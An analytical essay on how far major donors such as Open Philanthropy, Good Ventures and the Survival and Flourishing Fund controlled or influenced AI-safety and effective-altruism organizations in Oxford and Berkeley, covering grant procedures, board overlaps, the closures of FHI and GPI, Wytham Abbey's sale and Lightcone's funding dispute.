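Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite its "strong reservations". It was unsure of its own judgment, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. It also wanted more varied approaches in the field, and thought MIRI deserved something for the time its staff had spent on the review. These reasons count against the idea that Open Philanthropy funded only people it agreed with.

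When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was unlikely to still be renewing its support in two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. This was a threat to withdraw money, but MIRI could have survived without it, because it had at least $2.4 million in reserve, more than a year's spending, and expected between $1.6 million and $2 million from other sources in 2016.

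MIRI had announced a second research program, closer to mainstream machine learning, in May 2016, and Open Philanthropy thought it might rate that work more highly than the older program. The announcement came three months before the grant, so the grant's terms cannot have caused the change. But the two organizations had been talking for years, and MIRI may have known its potential donor's preferences and been influenced by them. Open Philanthropy did not make MIRI give up its older program, and in October 2017 it raised its support to $1.25 million a year.

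Open Philanthropy's formal powers over GPI were similar, but the same warning would have been much harder for GPI to ignore.

### One committee for Oxford and Berkeley

By 2019 Open Philanthropy had shifted the job of sizing several of its largest grants in the effective altruism community from a single program officer to a small group of staff and outside advisers. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read material from the applicants and met to discuss them. Each member then divided a set budget among the applicants, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged their allocations.

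If five members vote on a grant to GPI, and four choose $4 million while the fifth chooses nothing, GPI gets the average, $3.2 million. The objector reduces the grant by $800,000 but can't block it, and a single enthusiast couldn't secure the full amount alone.

The committee set at least $23.7 million of awards to groups on both sides of the Atlantic.

| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
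| MIRI | February 2019 | $2,652,500 |
| MIRI | February 2020 | $7,703,750 |
| FHI, Research Scholars Programme | May 2020 | $1,586,224 |
| FHI, doctoral positions | 2020 | $939,263 |
| GPI | 2020 | $3,298,715 |
| CEA, two grants | After January 2020 | $7,500,000 |
| **Total** | | **$23,680,452** |

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* explains that the arguments for and against the grant had hardly changed since earlier support, but that the committee's combined judgment set the amount. The descriptions for GPI, MIRI and CEA have almost the same wording.

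The committee is the clearest case of common decision-making in Open Philanthropy's records. When its members divided a fixed budget, a larger grant to MIRI could mean a smaller one for FHI. Open Philanthropy called the members "a small set of close-in people", but its account of the committee does not name them, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them worked for a recipient.

Open Philanthropy said it did not allow external investigators, outsiders who recommended individual grants, to recommend grants to organizations they were affiliated with. One of these investigators was CEA's co-founder William MacAskill, who recommended support for a group that campaigns for a different voting system. It is unclear whether the rule also applied to the committee's advisers.

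The procedure gave committee members power over grant amounts, but not over research plans or appointments. Open Philanthropy also admitted that it did not understand these recipients well enough to provide sufficient oversight, and that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated them. This is hard to reconcile with close control. But Open Philanthropy worried about oversight partly because it provided so much of the groups' funding, as Pfeffer and Salancik would expect of a major supplier. It disbanded the committee in February 2022 and gave the work to two of its grantmaking teams.

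### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process (short for "simulation process") gives the donor a more direct role in the decision. The usual steps are as follows.

1. Tallinn sets out his priorities in writing. They guide the evaluators, who may still support work outside them.
2. For each applicant, an evaluator estimates the value of the first dollar and the amount beyond which more money would be useless. The evaluator can also adjust how quickly the value falls in between.
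3. The evaluators discuss the applicants and revise their numbers.
4. Tallinn enters similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he values giving each of them more money to direct.
5. Software hands out a small sum at a time, such as $1,000. Each sum goes to the evaluator with the highest value on Tallinn's curves at that point, then to the applicant with the highest value on that evaluator's curves.
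6. Tallinn makes any final adjustments.

A simplified example shows how much the fourth step matters. Two imaginary evaluators, Ann and Ben, are considering one institute in Oxford and one in Berkeley. The donor has $400,000, which the software hands out in blocks of $100,000. The table shows how much each evaluator values each further block.

| Block | Ann, Oxford | Ann, Berkeley | Ben, Oxford | Ben, Berkeley |
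|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Second $100,000 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Third $100,000 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Fourth $100,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the donor's values for successive blocks are 10, 8, 6 and 4 for Ann, and 9, 7, 5 and 3 for Ben. The software picks the four highest, so Ann and Ben take turns and direct two blocks each. Ann sends hers to Oxford and Ben sends his to Berkeley, so each institute gets $200,000.

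Suppose the donor trusts Ben more, with values of 10, 8, 7 and 5 for him and 6, 3, 1 and 0 for Ann. Ben then directs three blocks and Ann one, so Berkeley gets $300,000 and Oxford $100,000. The donor has moved $100,000 from Oxford to Berkeley without expressing an opinion about either institute.

The example also shows that a group can get funding with the support of only one evaluator. Ben could send $300,000 to Berkeley even if Ann thought its work worthless, unless she persuaded him otherwise. Unusual groups therefore have a better chance than under majority voting. But evaluators have limited time and tend to rely on what they already know about applicants. In the second half of 2021, most of the money went to organizations with explicit links to effective altruism, although the fund has no formal connection to the movement.

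Tallinn's discretion as donor appears to have been large in 2025. That year the Survival and Flourishing Fund had a main panel of six evaluators and two panels of three, called the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track. The fund expected each of the smaller panels to direct between $2 million and $4 million, but the Freedom panel directed $13.99 million, nearly eight times the Fairness panel's $1.8 million. Evaluators could run out of applicants they liked, but the most likely explanation is that Tallinn trusted the Freedom panel more.

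The panels favored different groups. The fund also used a simulated evaluator, whose numbers were an average of everyone's.

| Recipient in 2025 | Main panel | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | – | $12,000 | $154,000 | $144,000 |
| GovAI | – | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
| Lightcone | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | – | $40,000 |
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | – | – |

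The amounts include matching pledges. A blank may mean that another evaluator funded the applicant first, not that the panel disliked it. Even so, if everyone involved had the same plan, it would probably have produced a different pattern. The Oxford Martin initiative got about half of its money from the panel that Tallinn seems to have trusted least, and MIRI got almost all of its recommendation from the one he seems to have trusted most. Because the evaluators disagreed, he had more choice about which view to back.

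Tallinn can also bypass the evaluators. In late 2023 he made what the Survival and Flourishing Fund called a "unilateral grant" to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, above what the process had recommended. The Initiative Committee consists of Tallinn, the fund's advisers and two to five anonymous voters, according to text from the fund copied by Longterm Wiki. In 2024 that committee gave Lightcone nearly four times as much as the main round did.

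Tallinn thus had a great deal of control over where his money went, but none of these procedures gave him a vote on a recipient's leaders or a veto over its research. A matching pledge does impose a condition, but only on fundraising.

### Regranting at the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund let many more people choose grants. In late February 2022 it gave budgets to 20 outsiders, whom it called regrantors. By early April it had more than 100 regrantors, with budgets ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars. It also had over 60 people who could recommend grants but had no budget. The fund set aside more than $100 million for the experiment.

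A regrantor who found a promising project sent it to the fund's staff. The staff checked it mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the wider community, and usually decided within 72 hours. This screening let them veto grants, but not what recipients did afterwards.

The staff could also influence regrantors through pay. The fund paid regrantors partly according to the volume and quality of their grants, and paid them more if it later funded the same projects itself, so a regrantor who wanted to earn more had a reason to guess what the staff would approve of. The fund could also increase the budgets of regrantors whose choices it liked.

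The fund was more centralized than its large number of regrantors suggests. By mid-2022, regrantors had directed about $31 million of its $132 million, while the staff had chosen 25 grants and investments worth about $73 million, or 55% of the total. CEA's $13.9 million must have been one of these 25, because it was more than any single cause had received in total from either the regrantors or the open applications. A handful of people, led by Nick Beckstead, therefore made the biggest grant to an organization with Oxford origins.

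### The same people on both sides

Beckstead took part in grant decisions on almost every older group in Oxford and Berkeley. He had been a research fellow at FHI before he joined Open Philanthropy, where he investigated the 2016 grant to MIRI and the 2018 awards to FHI and GPI. The FHI and GPI awards total $15.4 million, about a third of everything Open Philanthropy gave to research groups in Oxford.

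While Nick Beckstead worked at Open Philanthropy, he sat on the board of the British charity behind CEA and chaired the board of its American counterpart, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Nick Beckstead*. He was still on the British charity's board when he ran the Future Fund, so he had responsibilities to both the donor and the recipient of the $13.9 million that went to CEA. Recusal could have kept him out of particular decisions, but it would not have changed how well each side knew the other's plans.

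Claire Zabel had a similar pair of roles. According to Open Philanthropy, she spent more than five years leading its team for building up the field of catastrophic risk. She was also one of five trustees of Effective Ventures' British charity, along with Beckstead, MacAskill and Cotton-Barratt. The American charity's board had even closer ties to the donor. At one point all its members were current or former Open Philanthropy employees: Beckstead, Zachary Robinson, Nicole Ross and Eli Rose.

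Trustees oversee a charity and can replace its chief executive, so these boards are the strongest evidence in the records of control over leaders, but they don't prove it. Trustees have a legal duty to the charity rather than to a donor, and only Rose still worked for Open Philanthropy when all four served together. The overlap also involves only CEA and its sister projects. FHI and GPI belonged to the university, and a seat on Effective Ventures' board gave no authority over their directors.

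People from organizations that received grants have also helped choose grants. Andrew Critch of CHAI and BERI helped invent the S-process, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's donors have supported both organizations. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours was an evaluator in 2024, according to the fund. Two of MIRI's leaders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, were on the main panel in 2025.

Under the fund's procedure, evaluators with a conflict of interest stay out of the discussion of that applicant and cannot send it money. The rule seems to have worked for MIRI, because 97% of the money recommended for it came from the Freedom panel, where neither Soares nor Bourgon sat. The rule is less effective against favors between friends, since a colleague on another panel can still support the group. But the evaluators change often enough to make a lasting arrangement difficult. None of the three named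 members of the main panel in 2024 is among the four named for 2025, though all three named members of the smaller panels returned.

Lightcone has received grants and now runs Lightcone Commons, a system for making them. Donors keep full control of their money and can defer to evaluators as much as they like, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*. If two donors want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. For a $100,000 grant, a donor giving $3 million in the round would contribute $75,000, and a donor giving $1 million would contribute $25,000.

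Lightcone takes 3% of the money passing through the platform, and evaluators receive 2% of what donors let them direct. On a $10 million round, Lightcone would receive $300,000 and the evaluators $200,000. Evaluators therefore have a financial reason to keep the donors' trust. Tallinn and Moskovitz have both given Lightcone large grants and now rely on it for part of their grantmaking, so they and Lightcone depend on each other.

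### The seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy once obtained a formal role in running an organization it supported. In 2017 it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco. The grant came with a board seat for a few years, which went to Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. The stated aim was to help with OpenAI's governance at an early and important stage.

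It is difficult to tell how much Karnofsky achieved. In *what happened to the openphil openai board seat*, a forum discussion, someone who had talked to him about it said that he spoke up for safety and governance and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. However, one can rarely prove that a single director changed a board's decisions. The same person thought that OpenAI would have started without the grant but would have needed to raise more money sooner. Another participant replied that the extra money could have paid for experiments whose results attracted later investors. Neither account suggests that Open Philanthropy could tell OpenAI what to do.

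Grants rarely come with a board seat like the one at OpenAI, though large investors in young technology companies often join the board. According to the discussion, OpenAI's Sam Altman offered the seat as a friendly invitation, not as a condition of the grant. Still, a director can vote on who runs the organization, and Open Philanthropy mentions no comparable right in its descriptions of its main grants to FHI and GPI.

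That contrast is weaker evidence of donors' restraint in Oxford than it first appears, because FHI and GPI were parts of a university and had no independent corporate board for a donor to join. The nearest equivalent was FHI's supporting charity, where Tallinn and Beckstead were trustees, but it handled little money.

MIRI is a better comparison because it is an independent charity with its own board. Open Philanthropy had serious doubts about MIRI's research, management and dealings with other scientists, which might have led a donor to ask for a board seat. No such request appears in the published descriptions of the 2016 and 2020 grants.

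## Testing for control in what happened when donors and institutions parted ways

An independent institute behaves differently from an obedient one only when the institute and its donor want different things. A donor with control should then get its way, or the institute should fail. If the institute carries on as before, the donor had influence at most.

This test is imperfect, because an institute can run out of money without having disobeyed anyone, and a recipient that gives in early leaves no visible dispute. The known disputes are still better evidence than grant terms, because one side usually lost. None clearly shows a donor forcing an Oxford institute or a Bay Area organization to act against its wishes, though the sale of Wytham Abbey comes closest. The closure of FHI is the weakest example.

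### FHI and the Faculty of Philosophy

Open Philanthropy wanted FHI to grow. According to Sandberg, its 2018 donation was the largest Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received, and the institute had around 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and adds that the faculty sometimes relaxed it after negotiation. By June 2022 FHI was back to its 2017 size.

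The most direct test of a donor's power over an Oxford institute came when FHI asked its largest donor, Open Philanthropy, to urge the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this went down badly at Oxford, and the restrictions remained.

Donors could still go around the university, using BERI and Effective Ventures to pay for services, running costs and an office, but only the university could give someone a university job. In 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded $3.1 million for early-career researchers at FHI. A former employee said the Research Scholars Programme still could not take on a new group the following year. Jan Kulveit, who led FHI's forecasting of the Covid-19 pandemic, was offered a philanthropic grant for outside software engineers to extend the forecasts to the whole world, but the university's procedures made it too difficult to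 accept.

FHI's staff and the university disagree about who was to blame. Several staff members told Ough that relations worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment. The university complained that FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the official email system and traveled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest, forgot to cancel it and left the faculty with the bill. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been FHI's administrator, thought the institute constantly suffered heavily for being uncooperative. Sandberg largely agrees, writing that FHI put too little effort into university politics and sometimes misjudged how its messages would sound.

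The comparison with GPI supports the view that the quarrel was about FHI in particular. GPI belonged to the same faculty, had offices in the same building and relied on the same main donor, yet it kept hiring. If the faculty had objected to Open Philanthropy's money itself, it would presumably have restricted both institutes.

Looking for a way out, FHI's senior staff discussed hiring a chief executive to take over management from Nick Bostrom, joining an Oxford college, moving to the physics department and leaving the university altogether. Many of them valued the connection with Oxford too much to leave. GovAI left in 2021. It attributed the move to Allan Dafoe's job at DeepMind, while Sandberg says the group wanted to escape the faculty's restrictions, and both may be true. Once outside, GovAI could hire freely and received $8.8 million from Open Philanthropy, but it no longer had a university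 that could limit its donors' influence, as Oxford did for FHI while also obstructing FHI's donors.

In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public, and the university suspended him while it investigated. It cleared him in August, saying it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Later that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement. The institute shut on April 16, 2024. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure from a university IT worker who had come for his computer.

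Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason for the closure was that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. He denied that the email had anything to do with it. Publicly, a spokesperson only called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers, according to *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* in the student newspaper Cherwell. The university told Ough only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. Neither side attributed the closure to a donor or a shortage of money, and FHI had money it could not spend. The case is therefore not evidence of donor control or influence. The faculty had the power to decide who worked at FHI, and used it against the wishes of both the institute and its largest funder.

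FHI's earlier funders arguably had more effect on its research than Open Philanthropy did. In its first years, the institute took on work it considered less important because grants for that work were available, and it studied risk models in insurance because the insurer Amlin was paying. Sandberg remembers Open Philanthropy's money as unrestricted and liberating, although Open Philanthropy labeled only a tenth of its awards to FHI as general support. But he also describes the donor as sharing FHI's mission, and researchers have little reason to notice that a grant is restricted to work they would have chosen anyway.

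### Why GPI closed

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is a harder case because there was no public quarrel. It announced on its website that it had closed at the end of July 2025 and that other researchers would continue parts of its work, but it did not say why it closed.

Money is a plausible cause. Open Philanthropy's grants to GPI averaged about $2.3 million a year over GPI's existence, and the last one found, from October 2023, was for $3.1 million. At the average rate, that grant would have lasted until early 2025, or somewhat longer if GPI had savings from earlier grants. The $252,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2024 and then dropped would have paid for only about six more weeks.

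Eva Vivalt, on leave from the University of Toronto, had succeeded the founding director, Hilary Greaves, as she explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. Before the closure, Vivalt resigned for personal reasons, and the philosopher Adam Bales became acting director. As she left, Vivalt acknowledged that money was less freely available than before. She denied that this was why GPI had cut back a fellowship for doctoral students, saying the fellowship took up too much of its researchers' time. She also pointed out that GPI had funders besides Open Philanthropy, so it depended less on that one donor than the grant records suggest.

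A third possibility is the faculty, which had just closed FHI. But GPI had better relations with the faculty than FHI did, and in November 2024 Ough still described GPI as the institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy.

The timing makes a shortage of money the most likely explanation, but doesn't rule out the others. Even if Open Philanthropy did decline to renew its support, that would show how much GPI depended on the money without showing that Open Philanthropy controlled GPI. Showing control would require evidence that Open Philanthropy had asked for something and GPI had refused, and no such request is known. The case does show that a donor of this size could affect an institute without giving it orders. If the donor stopped paying, an institute with no comparable second funder had perhaps a year or two to find one.

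### The sale of Wytham Abbey

Open Philanthropy got what it wanted at Wytham Abbey, the conference house near Oxford. Daniel, the evaluator who recommended that it end its funding, knew Oxford well, having helped run FHI's Research Scholars Programme. Effective Ventures then closed the project in the spring of 2024 and put the house up for sale. The project had money only until the end of April. *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* describes the sale as a decision by the Effective Ventures board "after input from the Abbey's major donors".

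The donor concluded that the house was not worth the cost and withdrew, and the charity sold it within two years. Donor control would produce this pattern, and the board's past ties to Open Philanthropy also fit it.

However, the original grants had provided for a review and a possible sale, so Effective Ventures had accepted that possibility before it bought the house. There is also no sign that the trustees wanted to keep it. They had recently agreed to pay $26.8 million to FTX's creditors, and a large old house with no operating budget would have been a burden. The people running the venue lost their project, but the board may have been glad to be rid of the house. The case is best described as very strong influence, because it would count as control only if the trustees had wanted to keep the venue going and could not.

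### Good Ventures overrules its grantmaker

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, announced that it would leave a few areas and stop entering new ones for the time being. The cuts amounted to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one program. Good Ventures, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision. It said that the cuts were not a judgment on the value of the grantees' work and that its leaders did not have the time and energy to engage with so many causes.

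Dustin Moskovitz soon gave a fuller account in public. He felt responsible for whatever his money paid for, and he was tired of defending grants he had doubts about. Some people in San Francisco, for instance, blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but in 2019 he had funded unrelated work by a group that later supported Boudin. Moskovitz had once suggested giving a large endowment to an independent body, which could make the riskier grants without him. His team persuaded him that critics would hold him responsible anyway.

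Open Philanthropy's staff disagreed with at least part of the decision. They had been interested in research on digital minds (whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally), but Good Ventures would not fund it. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, apologized to the groups that lost money and warned that his staff would now have to meet a higher bar in other areas too. Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, predicted that many of the staff would say they could no longer make some of their most valuable grants.

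The clearest example in these records of a donor overruling anyone is Good Ventures overruling Open Philanthropy, its grantmaker, rather than a grant recipient. Good Ventures was deciding how to spend its own money, and Open Philanthropy remained free to recommend the same projects to other donors, whom it immediately invited to come forward. But that freedom made little difference while no other donor of similar size was interested. Moskovitz similarly argued that his own apparent power came from the absence of other funders and not from any formal control, and he offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board. His board seat did give him some formal power, but less than his ability to stop funding, because the other directors could outvote him.

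It is hard to establish who lost money because neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the affected areas or groups, according to the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*. The known areas include the welfare of wild animals and of farmed shrimp and insects, digital minds, and much of the rationality community around LessWrong. In the same discussion, someone from Rethink Priorities, a research group on neither side of the Oxford and Bay Area comparison, reported that another foundation, the Navigation Fund, had promised to sustain the group's work on insects through 2026. The group's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure replacement funding. A recipient's ability to survive a withdrawal depended partly on whether another funder cared about the same subject.

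No Oxford institute is known to have lost a grant because of this decision. GPI is the most likely candidate, since it had a growing program on digital minds and closed thirteen months after the decision. But it also did a lot of work in areas that Good Ventures still supported, and its closure may have been unrelated.

Good Ventures partly reversed itself in October 2025 and became willing to consider grants for digital minds, a wider range of right-of-center groups working on AI policy, and some research on the long-term future. Nothing suggests that the groups concerned had changed their views to regain its support.

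### Lightcone loses a donor and gets him back

Lightcone is the best test in the Bay Area because it lost its largest institutional funder and then argued with that funder in public.

Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw before the 2024 announcement. It first stopped funding Lightcone's work other than LessWrong, and its last award, in October 2023, included an "exit grant". Habryka said this was a large part of why he stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, which he had hoped would attract more large donors and make the field less reliant on Open Philanthropy. He also complained that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him from such projects several times.

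Lightcone did give way on that point. Open Philanthropy had not forbidden Lightspeed, and it may reasonably have thought that Tallinn, whose money the program distributed, was the right person to pay for it. But withdrawing its own money from the program made it much harder to continue, and Lightcone dropped it. This is influence as defined here, and it was a loss to other groups, because the program was meant to give them more choice of donors. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have discouraged it, and that he too wanted more funders in the field. The effect was not permanent, since in 2026 Lightcone started Lightcone Commons, which has a similar purpose.

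The 2024 decision closed off the remaining funding. Habryka called it a blacklist of a whole community. Moskovitz replied that he could not get to know everyone in that community and had disagreed with too many of the results to trust it by default. He particularly disliked the rationalists' habit of discussing offensive ideas separately from their social effects, which he thought made room for people he did not want to support. He suggested that they find donors who believed in their approach if they wanted complete freedom in how they spent money.

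Lightcone appealed to its readers for money and kept both LessWrong and its conference venue. By 2025, most of its income came from private individuals and the venue. During the argument, Habryka told Moskovitz that the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were, on balance, quite bad for the world. His willingness to say this suggests that the donor did not control Lightcone, and Lightcone's survival shows that it could operate without the donor's money.

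However, it had unusual advantages. Tallinn had lent it the money for the venue and paid for its settlement with FTX's creditors, so its independence from one shared donor depended partly on another. It also had a hotel to rent out, unlike a research institute at a university.

Moskovitz returned in 2026. Assuming again that the second figure in each shared entry on that year's Survival and Flourishing Fund list is his, he gave Lightcone $3,011,000, the most he gave any recipient in the round and about a tenth of his total. He also supported several projects closely connected with Lightcone or MIRI.

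| Project in 2026 | Receiving charity | Tallinn, grants | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone | Lightcone | $178,000 | $3,011,000 |
| Missing Measures | Lightcone | $70,000 | $206,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | MIRI | $65,000 | $435,000 |
| AI Impacts | MIRI | $112,000 | $239,000 |
| **Total** | | **$425,000** | **$3,891,000** |

The list gives no reason for his return, but the S-process could explain it. It would address Moskovitz's complaint about time, because the evaluators did most of the work. He also need not have singled out Lightcone himself, and may simply have trusted evaluators who thought highly of it.

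The way the cost was divided makes an accident unlikely. Tallinn and Moskovitz gave similar amounts in the round as a whole, so if they had split each grant in proportion, Tallinn would have paid nearly half of Lightcone's. Instead, Moskovitz paid almost 95% of the unconditional money. Either he or the evaluators he trusted must have rated Lightcone much more highly than Tallinn's side did, or the two donors agreed on some other way to divide the cost. The fund's procedure also does nothing about his other complaint, which concerned his reputation. His name now appears on a public list beside an organization he had not wanted to answer for, so he seems to have changed his mind on that point at least.

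Nothing in Lightcone's public conduct suggests that it made concessions, though it may have done so in private talks beforehand. It had already shown that it could manage without the donor's money. In this dispute, he seems to have changed his position more than Lightcone did. Lightcone will be more vulnerable in future, because he supplied most of its known donations in 2026 and could stop giving again.

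### MIRI after its last large grant

Open Philanthropy made its last large grant to MIRI in February 2020. Despite its warning in 2016, it had renewed its support three times before stopping. If Open Philanthropy had controlled MIRI through its grants, MIRI would probably have adopted the kind of research Open Philanthropy preferred, or shrunk once the last grant ran out.

At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the research program it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. From about 2022 it put most of its effort into public communication and policy, arguing that governments should halt the race to build machines more capable than people. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, made this case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

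This mostly moved MIRI away from the approach of its old donor, Open Philanthropy, though in one respect it brought the two closer. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had doubted in 2016 that MIRI's theoretical research would help, and MIRI itself came to expect little from much of its technical work. But Open Philanthropy had hoped for research closer to mainstream machine learning, and it spent heavily on groups that did such work, including Redwood Research and FAR.AI. MIRI instead began campaigning against the development that those groups were trying to make safer.

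MIRI could afford to change direction because it received large cryptocurrency gifts in 2021, just as Open Philanthropy's two-year grant was running out. It therefore had several years' spending in reserve and no grant renewal to protect. Its independence after 2021 shows what an organization can do with large reserves, but is weak evidence of how MIRI would have behaved with GPI's finances.

Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026, about four years after the change. If this was a reward for giving up the research his grantmaker disliked, it came very late, and MIRI had no way of knowing it would come. His other gifts suggest that his own opinions had shifted. In the 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he gave $480,000 to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, and $166,000 to a network for research on agent foundations, the field of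 MIRI's original program. The fund's evaluators may have been responsible for those two choices, but the gift to MIRI was his own decision.

MIRI's case before 2026 is not evidence of control or of much influence. That may now change, because MIRI might well want another gift of that size.

### Fear of offending donors

Even without threats, a donor can affect what people write if they expect criticism to cost them money. The best-known complaint of this kind concerns *Democratising Risk*, a late 2021 paper in which Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of Cambridge University argued that the study of existential risk relied too heavily on the values of a small, unrepresentative group. Cremer reported that some colleagues had urged them not to publish and had warned that the paper might cost them and their institutions funding from effective altruist donors.

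A colleague's warning is better evidence of what the colleague feared than of what a donor would have done. Some of the objections may also have been to the quality of the argument, which an author can easily mistake for a charge of disloyalty to a cause. The paper was published, and no donor is known to have punished either institution for it. Open Philanthropy made its last direct award to FHI in November 2021, just before publication, but the faculty's restrictions on fundraising were already in force, and a year later Open Philanthropy paid £1.5 million for FHI's office space.

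These replies do not fully answer the complaint. If the warnings had worked, the paper would not exist and nobody would have heard about the warnings. One published critique cannot show how many others their authors abandoned. People in a small field also have reason to be cautious when the same few donors pay for most of the jobs, since a researcher who offends a donor in Oxford may have trouble finding work in Berkeley.

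Moskovitz has accepted that something like this happened at Open Philanthropy. When Habryka told him in 2024 that its employees had become wary of supporting certain people and ideas, he replied that Habryka probably knew their feelings better than he did. He agreed that his decisions had had a "chilling effect", said he had not intended one and promised to try to reduce it. As far as he knew, nobody had lost a job over it. His admission is more persuasive than an anonymous complaint because he had nothing to gain by making it, but it concerns his grantmaker's staff, not researchers at an institute.

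The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is the best counterexample in Oxford. Its researchers kept publishing criticism of their main donor's assumptions almost until the end. According to GPI's publication list, David Thorstad's "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk" appeared in a leading ethics journal in 2024. That year he also wrote a working paper questioning mathematical results that others had used to argue that AI systems would seek power. He and Greaves, one of the main defenders of longtermism (the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority), co-edited a book on the subject. GPI's researchers may have felt free to write such papers partly because philosophers with good publications can find jobs at universities with no ties to Open Philanthropy.

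Most junior researchers had less protection. Sandberg reports that FHI hired people on two- or three-year contracts and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. He defends this as the only way to take chances on unusual candidates in a university that could hardly dismiss anyone. But short contracts also gave researchers a reason to avoid trouble, whatever the donors thought. If Cremer's colleagues were afraid, some of that fear came from the way Oxford and FHI employed people. Donors contributed to it through their influence, which was probably unintended and was strongest over researchers with the fewest alternatives.
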